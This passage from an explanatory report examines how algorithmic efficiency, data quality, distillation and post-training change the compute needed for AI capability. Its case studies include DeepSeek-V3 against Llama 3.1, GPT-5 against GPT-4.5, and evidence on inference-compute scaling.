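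Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quantifies this using figures from the first version of the MIT paper. From 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it did, the methods in the study became 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. With every training run held at 10^18 FLOP, they became only 155 times as efficient. The compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even in the second case, progress was not steady, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. Using results from the revised experiment would narrow the gap between the two cases, since they show a smaller advantage for the Transformer in large runs.

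Forethought also argues that the MIT paper understates scale dependence by treating mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold saving in compute. Two other studies found that the saving grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely. One found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20.

Forethought considers it plausible that progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing, but sees the experiment as only weak evidence for this. If each scale of compute favours different methods, past progress at small scales is a poor guide to what researchers could find at the much larger scale where growth might stop. There may be more or fewer good methods to find at 10^27 FLOP than there were at 10^18.

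### Tests on somewhat larger models

Sanderson and colleagues looked at whether efficiency gains depend on scale, using models closer to practical size. They divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They tested five techniques on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. The table shows how much compute each technique saved compared with an unmodified model of the same size. A figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

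| Technique | Expected type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary positional encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

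Sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, almost doubled the compute needed in the smaller model but did little harm in the larger one. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share data, followed the same pattern, so a researcher who tested either technique only on small models would have rejected it.

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their two categories, but the support for the compute-independent category is doubtful. The combined saving from those techniques fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, so they seem to depend on scale too, in the opposite direction. Neither of the compute-dependent techniques produced a saving in training at either size. Two sizes are too few to fit a trend, but the tests do show that a technique's saving can change a lot between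 a small model and one roughly twice its size, so treating any single multiplier as a constant is risky.

FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 by moving less data between a chip's slow and fast memory. It saved almost no FLOP, so a FLOP count doesn't measure this kind of progress.

### How much compute it takes to develop a method

Discovering a scale-dependent method may not take much compute, even though using it well does. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

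| Innovation | Year | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Lets each token draw directly on others | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Rotary positional encoding | 2021 | Represents the distance between tokens | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Calculates attention in blocks that fit in fast memory | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | Balances parameters and training data | 1.1 × 10^23 |
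| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. They rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so their inventors did not have to train a full model to check them, though several needed hundreds of chips. The compute used for the rest grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The experiments behind multi-token prediction used more compute than the training of GPT-3.

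Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of these innovations under a limit equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips instead. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the growth in experiments continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so limits near those levels might begin to matter.

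Barnett's conclusion and the MIT experiment need not conflict, because they measure different things. Barnett counts innovations, and half of the innovations need not supply half of the savings. A limit at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the discovery of the Transformer. But if the same limit had applied to every training run, developers would have received only a small part of the Transformer's benefit, because most of the savings appear only in large runs.

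Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, which can use much more compute than the published successes. The first paper on a method often doesn't show whether it works at scale, and the figures exclude the compute used in later tests. But researchers with less compute would probably have designed smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. His totals are therefore lower than the amount of compute researchers used, though they may still be higher than the amount they needed.

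### Data quality as a rival explanation

The MIT experiment did not compare training data, which is a serious omission if Beren (2025) is right that better data have been a main source of progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he also argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for progress that growth in compute does not explain. He sees 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of larger models and more data, and thinks new algorithms have contributed more since then, through reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and the optimiser Muon.

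*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) directly tests where the efficiency gains came from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger and more carefully filtered. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss would not have been a fair measure because it depends on the text.

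At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the sum of the two savings. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, but when they combined the newest recipe with the newest data, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year. Over six years that is a factor of 15, far below the 44 that the two savings would give if they multiplied, so the savings overlap, as they did in the MIT ablations.

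These results fit the MIT experiment better than the titles suggest. The oldest recipe in the data study was GPT-2, which is a Transformer, so the study could not measure the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. It also used the best balance of parameters and data for every model, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing. That leaves the smaller changes since 2019, which both experiments found save less than a factor of ten.

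The two experiments give different answers about what else matters, and neither can show what matters at frontier scale. A small model has little capacity, so filtering out poor text helps it a great deal. A large model can learn from more text, and heavy filtering leaves so little that it has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, the 12-fold saving from data would be smaller in a frontier run, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be larger. But the benchmarks in the data study were also narrow, favoring models trained on ordinary English web text. Models trained on a collection that added code, patents and scientific papers scored worse than those trained on OpenWebText, although such material might help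 a larger model with harder work.

None of these experiments covers post-training, which has produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct attempts, so it can teach little to a model that never succeeds. Forethought therefore suspects that post-training also depends strongly on scale, and cites reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Nobody has measured how much compute post-training saves at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Such an experiment would be hard to design because the result depends on every earlier stage of training and there is no agreed test of how well the model's new skills carry over to unfamiliar problems.

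## DeepSeek-V3 and catching up with less compute

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model V3, a full-scale test of more efficient methods. On most tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released, with less than a tenth of the training compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

### Estimating V3's compute

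V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Counting only the active parameters, the 6ND rule gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the same figure. That is about 11.5 times as much compute as V3 used.

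Two checks support the estimate. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, a ratio of about 10. These figures include the comparisons between tokens that the 6ND rule leaves out. The second check uses chip-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. If the estimate is right, each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 35% of the H100's peak, which is a normal utilisation.

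V3 also took less electricity to train than Llama. The power and overhead factors that Epoch AI used for Grok 4 give about 3.6 GWh for V3's full training run, and about 34 GWh for Llama's if Meta's chips averaged 40% utilisation.

### How the scores compare

DeepSeek tested several base models, which have had no post-training, under the same conditions. The table includes Qwen2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that also uses all its parameters for every token. Prediction error is measured in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

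| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | Prediction error | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.542 | 52.8% | 49.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.638 | 58.3% | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.548 | 64.4% | 61.6% | 65.2% |

V3 predicted text almost as well as Llama and scored more than ten points higher on each of the three benchmarks. Llama scored higher on a few other tests, including the reading test RACE-High, where it got 56.8% and V3 got 51.3%.

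The Qwen model beat Llama on MMLU-Pro and MATH with a fifth of the compute, even though it was much worse at predicting text. Part of V3's lead on these benchmarks therefore probably comes from its training data, in which DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code. The near tie between V3 and Llama in prediction error is better evidence of a general saving in compute.

After post-training, V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and Llama scored 51.1%, while the two were level on MMLU. DeepSeek ran this comparison itself, but its Llama scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA match those Meta published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than both on GPQA Diamond, at 65.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with V3's 24.9%.

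Llama came out five months before V3. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve about 1.6-fold in five months, so general progress explains little of the 11.5-fold gap. Most of the gap came from differences between the two developers. Meta had chosen a conventional design because it expected this to make training more stable.

### What saved the compute

V3's largest saving in FLOP came from its mixture of experts. Each layer of a Transformer contains an attention mechanism and a block that processes each token separately. In all but three of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced that block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. A short calculation scores the other 256 for their fit to the token, and only the eight highest-scoring experts process it. The model can therefore store what it learns in 671 billion parameters while using about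 5.5% of them for each token.

This works only if the tokens spread fairly evenly across the experts; otherwise some chips sit idle while others are overloaded. After every training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

A conventional model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute, but it would probably also have been better than V3, so the true saving is smaller. Existing estimates of the compute saved by mixtures of experts range from twofold to twentyfold. The design also requires enough memory to hold all 671 billion parameters, which FLOP counts don't measure.

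DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory a chip can do twice as many of these per second, which saves time and electricity but leaves the number of FLOP unchanged. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the precision of all the values that share its scale. So DeepSeek gave each small block of values its own scale, and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

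The gain in speed was smaller than the theoretical gain. V3's chips averaged slightly fewer FLOP per second than Meta's, which used 16-bit numbers. One likely reason is that a mixture of experts has to send tokens back and forth between chips, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

The change to attention mainly saves memory when the model is in use, and hardly affects training compute. To write the next token, a model needs stored data about all the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so the same chips can serve more users.

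### What the $5.6 million left out

News reports often gave V3's training cost as $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Those hours cover pre-training, an extension to longer texts, and post-training, which took 5,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, since it is based on chip rent.

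To test two of its techniques, DeepSeek trained eight smaller models on between 540 billion and 1.33 trillion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, these runs took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, more than GPT-3's training and about a ninth of V3's pre-training. This figure covers only the experiments that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes in enough detail to estimate their compute. If the final run was less than a quarter of DeepSeek's research compute, as at the companies Ostrovsky examined, that research compute would have cost more than $22 million.

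Training R1 added little to the cost. DeepSeek first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked which were correct. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its answers grew much longer. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained R1 with some worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

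Training on 512 chips took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about another 80 for R1. With 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data, the total is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. That seems too high, because each chip would have had to do about five times as much arithmetic per hour as in V3's pre-training.

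### Distillation and synthetic data

DeepSeek also used an early model from the R1 series to generate solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic, and included them in V3's post-training. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training are far too few to include training that R1 model, since R1-Zero alone took about 100,000. The base-model scores in the table were measured before post-training, so these solutions did not affect them.

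Training an older model, V2.5, on such solutions raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. It also doubled the average answer length, so part of the gain came from extra inference compute.

This is a form of distillation, with the R1-series model as the teacher and V3 as the student. An early example is DistilBERT, from 2019. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. Together, the two training runs took 103% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute BERT used to generate outputs for DistilBERT.

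DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training data for this at about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. The table estimates the compute behind the 7-billion-parameter version, assuming that DeepSeek trained it on each example once and that Alibaba had pre-trained it on 18 trillion tokens. R1's own training counts as 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

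| What the count includes | Total (FLOP) | R1's compute divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Training on R1's examples | 1.7 × 10^20 | 21,000 |
| Also R1's work in writing them | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7,500 |
| Also the student's pre-training | 7.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 |
| Also R1's training | 4.3 × 10^24 | 0.8 |

Even the 4.6-fold saving was for a model weaker than R1. The student scored 92.8% on MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on GPQA, where R1 scored 71.5%.

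Which compute to count depends on the question. A company that can already download both models needs only the compute in the second row. An estimate of the compute needed to reach this ability from scratch has to include everything. If ten students share one teacher, it is reasonable to count a tenth of the teacher's training toward each, which makes the saving about threefold.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, hides compute in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4. If phi-4 seemed to need a fifth of the compute of some older model, counting this extra compute would reduce the saving from fivefold to fourfold. That total would still leave out the compute used to train GPT-4o. Phi-4 is an extreme case because an unusually large share of its training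 text was synthetic, but any developer's reported training compute can be lower because another company has done some of the work.

### Who gains when training becomes more efficient

V3 shows that a company with modest means can match a model that took far more compute a few months earlier. This does not mean that the largest spenders lose their lead, because they can use better methods too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two consequences with a simple model:

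performance = f(h(investment))

Here h converts money into FLOP, and f converts FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve h and better methods improve f. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same investment also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. This lets the largest spenders reach capabilities that nobody had before.

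Suppose a capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and methods become three times as efficient each year. Three developers each have a fixed amount of training compute.

| Developer's training compute (FLOP) | Reaches the capability after | Largest developer's effective compute by then, relative to what the capability needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.0 years | 1× |
| 10^25 | 3.1 years | 10× |
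| 10^24 | 5.2 years | 100× |

Every developer gets the capability in the end, but their order never changes. The delay between two developers follows from the ratio of their compute:

delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

A tenfold difference in compute means a delay of 2.1 years when effective compute grows threefold a year. If all developers also increase their training compute fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay shrinks to about ten months.

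When all developers share an improvement, their ranking by compute stays the same, but a given capability takes less compute to reach. Compute can therefore still rank the leading developers while being a poor guide to who has that capability. The ranking fails when developers' methods differ enough, as they did for V3 and Llama. Llama was trained with far more compute, but V3 did better on most tests.

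The model also assumes that developers have only the capabilities of AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper, since people can also use a model over the internet, steal one, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its parameters. V3 is open-weight, and according to Zhao and colleagues, it can run on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second. The server's owner has V3's capabilities without having used any compute to train it.

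Leading developers have raised their spending faster than smaller ones and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens the gap between them. The gap narrows on tasks where useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, for example, so extra compute no longer gives anyone much of an advantage at that task. Specialised models can also be dangerous even when they use relatively little compute. The protein-prediction program AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

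In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe the time between a leading developer's discovery of a capability and its spread as a critical period. Governments can use this time to prepare defences, provided the developer tests its models and reports what it finds.

### Why companies with less compute still trail

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index had stayed roughly constant, even though the gap in training compute had grown. Many of the companies that make open-weight models are Chinese and have much less compute than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

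Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that having less compute helps a company invent new methods. A shortage of chips does give a company a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek's work on attention shows that this can succeed. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best methods save more in larger runs. The leading companies also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed the Transformer-based language model,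 scaling laws and reasoning models. This point is weaker, because Barnett's figures suggest that those companies may not have needed their large budgets to make the discoveries.

Companies can copy a rival's advance quickly. DeepSeek's R1 appeared within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and came close to it on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates R1's compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Even a company that knows exactly what to copy has to train a new model, which might take three months, while its rival keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs. The leaders can copy too, most easily from companies that publish their methods and models.

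Distillation, or training on a leader's outputs, is the most promising route to catching up, because it helps a company that is behind much more than the leader. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax's alleged use could have yielded about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Models trained this way tend to lose factual knowledge as they get smaller, and a leader can restrict access to its best models. A model also seems to need its own reinforcement learning to learn to reason in many different settings.

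Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot fully catch up, though it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough. V3's success against Llama is consistent with this conclusion. DeepSeek overcame an 11.5-fold difference in compute, but Llama's developer had chosen a less efficient design, and the best closed models still outscored V3 on several tests.

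Epoch AI tentatively attributes the constant lag to a gap in total compute, including compute for experiments, that has changed little, but it lacks the data to check this. Alternatively, the compute gap could have grown while distillation and the rapid spread of reasoning methods offset its effect.

The lag also depends on which companies release their models openly. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta, which once promoted open release, has been moving away from it. If a leading company openly released its best model, the lag would almost vanish without any change in compute or methods.

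## GPT-5, trained on less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Before GPT-5, each new whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, even though it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI trained both models, so a difference between companies can't explain the result, whereas DeepSeek needed less compute than Meta partly because Meta had chosen a less efficient design.

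### Estimating the two training runs

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's from the size of the cluster and the length of the training run. Satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, together with an outside estimate, suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run probably lasted 90 to 165 days, from about May to September 2024. At 40% utilisation, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest cluster and longest run give 5.7 × 10^26. The middle of both ranges gives about 2.7 × 10^26.

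Outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, or about 10^26 FLOP, which is just below the low end of the estimated range for GPT-4.5. Both estimates are rough, but GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

### Why OpenAI chose a smaller run

A model that continued the hundredfold pattern would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied around half of them for three months. Josh You called this "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

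OpenAI had also found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. According to Epoch AI, new methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as helpful as tripling pre-training compute. It also required far less additional compute, because post-training was a small part of the run.

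Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical case in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, or about a ninth as much. The $200 million is illustrative, since Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is also rough, because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

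The compute saving explains how a smaller run could do better. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because that would have taken too long. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write out many attempts at each problem, which takes a larger model more time and compute. Developers also have to run experiments to find settings that work and gather many good problems for the model to practise on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

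Epoch AI therefore thinks that OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though OpenAI could have made the same saving by distilling a large one. Epoch AI inferred these motives rather than getting them from OpenAI. The chip shortage supports the inference, since it would have constrained OpenAI whatever its preferences.

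### What reasoning training added

OpenAI's earlier models show that a little reasoning training can greatly improve benchmark scores. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 at its high setting, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

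In Denain's comparison of many models, GPQA accuracy rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, 10% more compute would add half a point, and a gain of 29 points would take about 260 times as much compute. On MATH Level 5, accuracy rose by 17 points per tenfold increase, so a gain of 45 points would take about 440 times as much. These multiples are probably too low, because the rates include the effect of better methods in newer models.

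However, o1 also uses more inference compute than GPT-4o, so the comparison measures what the two kinds of compute achieve together.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the same pattern and is better documented. It gained about 60 points on AIME over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used at most a fifth of the compute of the base model's pre-training. No developer would expect a comparable gain from a fifth more pre-training, although R1-Zero's longer answers again explain part of the improvement.

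### Why adding up the FLOP misleads

Training compute usually means the sum of pre-training and post-training compute, with every FLOP counted equally. Epoch AI uses this sum in its data. It was a reasonable measure when pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the total and post-training did little to raise capability.

The sum works badly when tripling either part has the same benefit. In that case, performance depends on the product of the two amounts:

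performance = f(pre-training compute × post-training compute)

Suppose two developers each use 10^26 FLOP, but the first puts 1% into reasoning training and the second puts in 10%. Multiplying each developer's pre-training share by its reasoning share gives 0.99 × 0.01 for the first and 0.90 × 0.10 for the second, which is about nine times as large. By the formula, the first developer would need about nine times as much pre-training compute to match the second's performance. The formula is a simplification that can hold only over a limited range, and only for tasks that reasoning training improves. Within that range, how a developer divides its compute can matter as much as a large difference in the total.

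Giving each FLOP of reasoning training a fixed, higher weight would not solve the problem because, as Epoch AI points out, the value of that training depends on the strength of the base model and the quality of the feedback. The feedback often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to judge answers. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The usual compute total excludes the compute for training and running such models. It also excludes work like that done for the Chinese model Kimi K2, whose developer used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

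Raising or lowering a law's compute threshold can correct for steady progress in pre-training, but not for a change in which kinds of compute matter.

### Why the early returns could not last

Reasoning training cost little at first because developers had done so little of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for it tenfold every four months. The table applies that rate to the illustrative model with $20 million of pre-training.

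| Months later | Post-training | Whole run | Whole run if post-training triples | Increase in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $22 million | $26 million | 1.2× |
| 4 | $20 million | $40 million | $80 million | 2.0× |
| 8 | $200 million | $220 million | $620 million | 2.8× |
| 12 | $2 billion | $2.02 billion | $6.02 billion | 3.0× |

At the start, tripling post-training adds less than a fifth to the cost of the run. A year later it triples the cost, so each improvement costs the developer as much as it would by scaling up everything. By then the run would also cost four times as much as Grok 4's. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at this rate for much more than another year, and that developers would return to larger training runs overall.

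This argument concerns cost and does not imply that reasoning training stops working. A developer that has made post-training as large as pre-training keeps the capability it gained. It then has to increase both, so its growth depends on how fast it can add chips. Epoch AI also acknowledged that growth might not return, because developers could run short of good text for pre-training or good practice problems for reinforcement learning.

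### Compute spent on answers

Game-playing programs showed decades ago that the same program can perform very differently depending on how long it computes. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second. AlphaGo Zero learned good moves in training but played far better when it could also search ahead. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) extend this idea to language models. They treat answering a question as a partly random walk through a model's learned skills, which has some chance of success and uses some compute. From this they derive the previously observed pattern that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute.

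Capability also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a natural way to combine the two is to add their logarithms:

capability ≈ a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × log₁₀(inference compute)

Here b is the gain from ten times the training compute, and c is the gain from ten times the inference compute. If b were 10 points and c were 5, using 100 times as much compute on each answer would make up for a tenfold smaller training run. Such a formula could combine both inputs into a single number. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues mention one earlier proposal to add inference to a scaling law, but it was an illustration that its author had not fitted to data.

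The formula assumes that b and c stay the same whatever the other input is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, provides evidence relevant to this assumption. It reports how frontier models' scores changed as the limit on tokens per attempt rose. The main experiment tested three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks.

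Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it learned whether each one was correct.

The table compares scores at these budgets with scores at the budgets evaluators typically use. The last column gives an estimate of c for each benchmark, calculated as the gain in score divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

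| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
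| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to benefit little from a larger budget, but the tested budget was only 1.4 times the typical one, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The return to inference compute ranges from almost nothing to about the return that Denain found for training compute on GPQA, so no single value of c fits all tasks.

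The gain from a larger token budget also varies between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most newer ones kept improving with larger budgets. In a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The newer models also used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve, but only on four of six benchmarks.

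These results suggest that the effects of training and inference multiply rather than add. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite similar evidence that, on some tasks, larger models did no better than smaller ones when they answered directly, but did better when they could reason step by step. An evaluator who allows only a short answer could therefore conclude that extra training compute had achieved nothing.

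The measured gains come partly from better reasoning and partly from more guesses. A task counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. A person using the model for an unsolved problem usually has no such feedback. The FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

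Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a token takes more FLOP in a larger model and the developers don't publish their models' sizes. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a wide range of budgets and compare models at the same budget. A claim that one model matches another with less training compute is more informative if it includes the inference compute of both.

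### Final runs and all research compute

GPT-5's lower compute total covers only the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of such runs with three companies' entire spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
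| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

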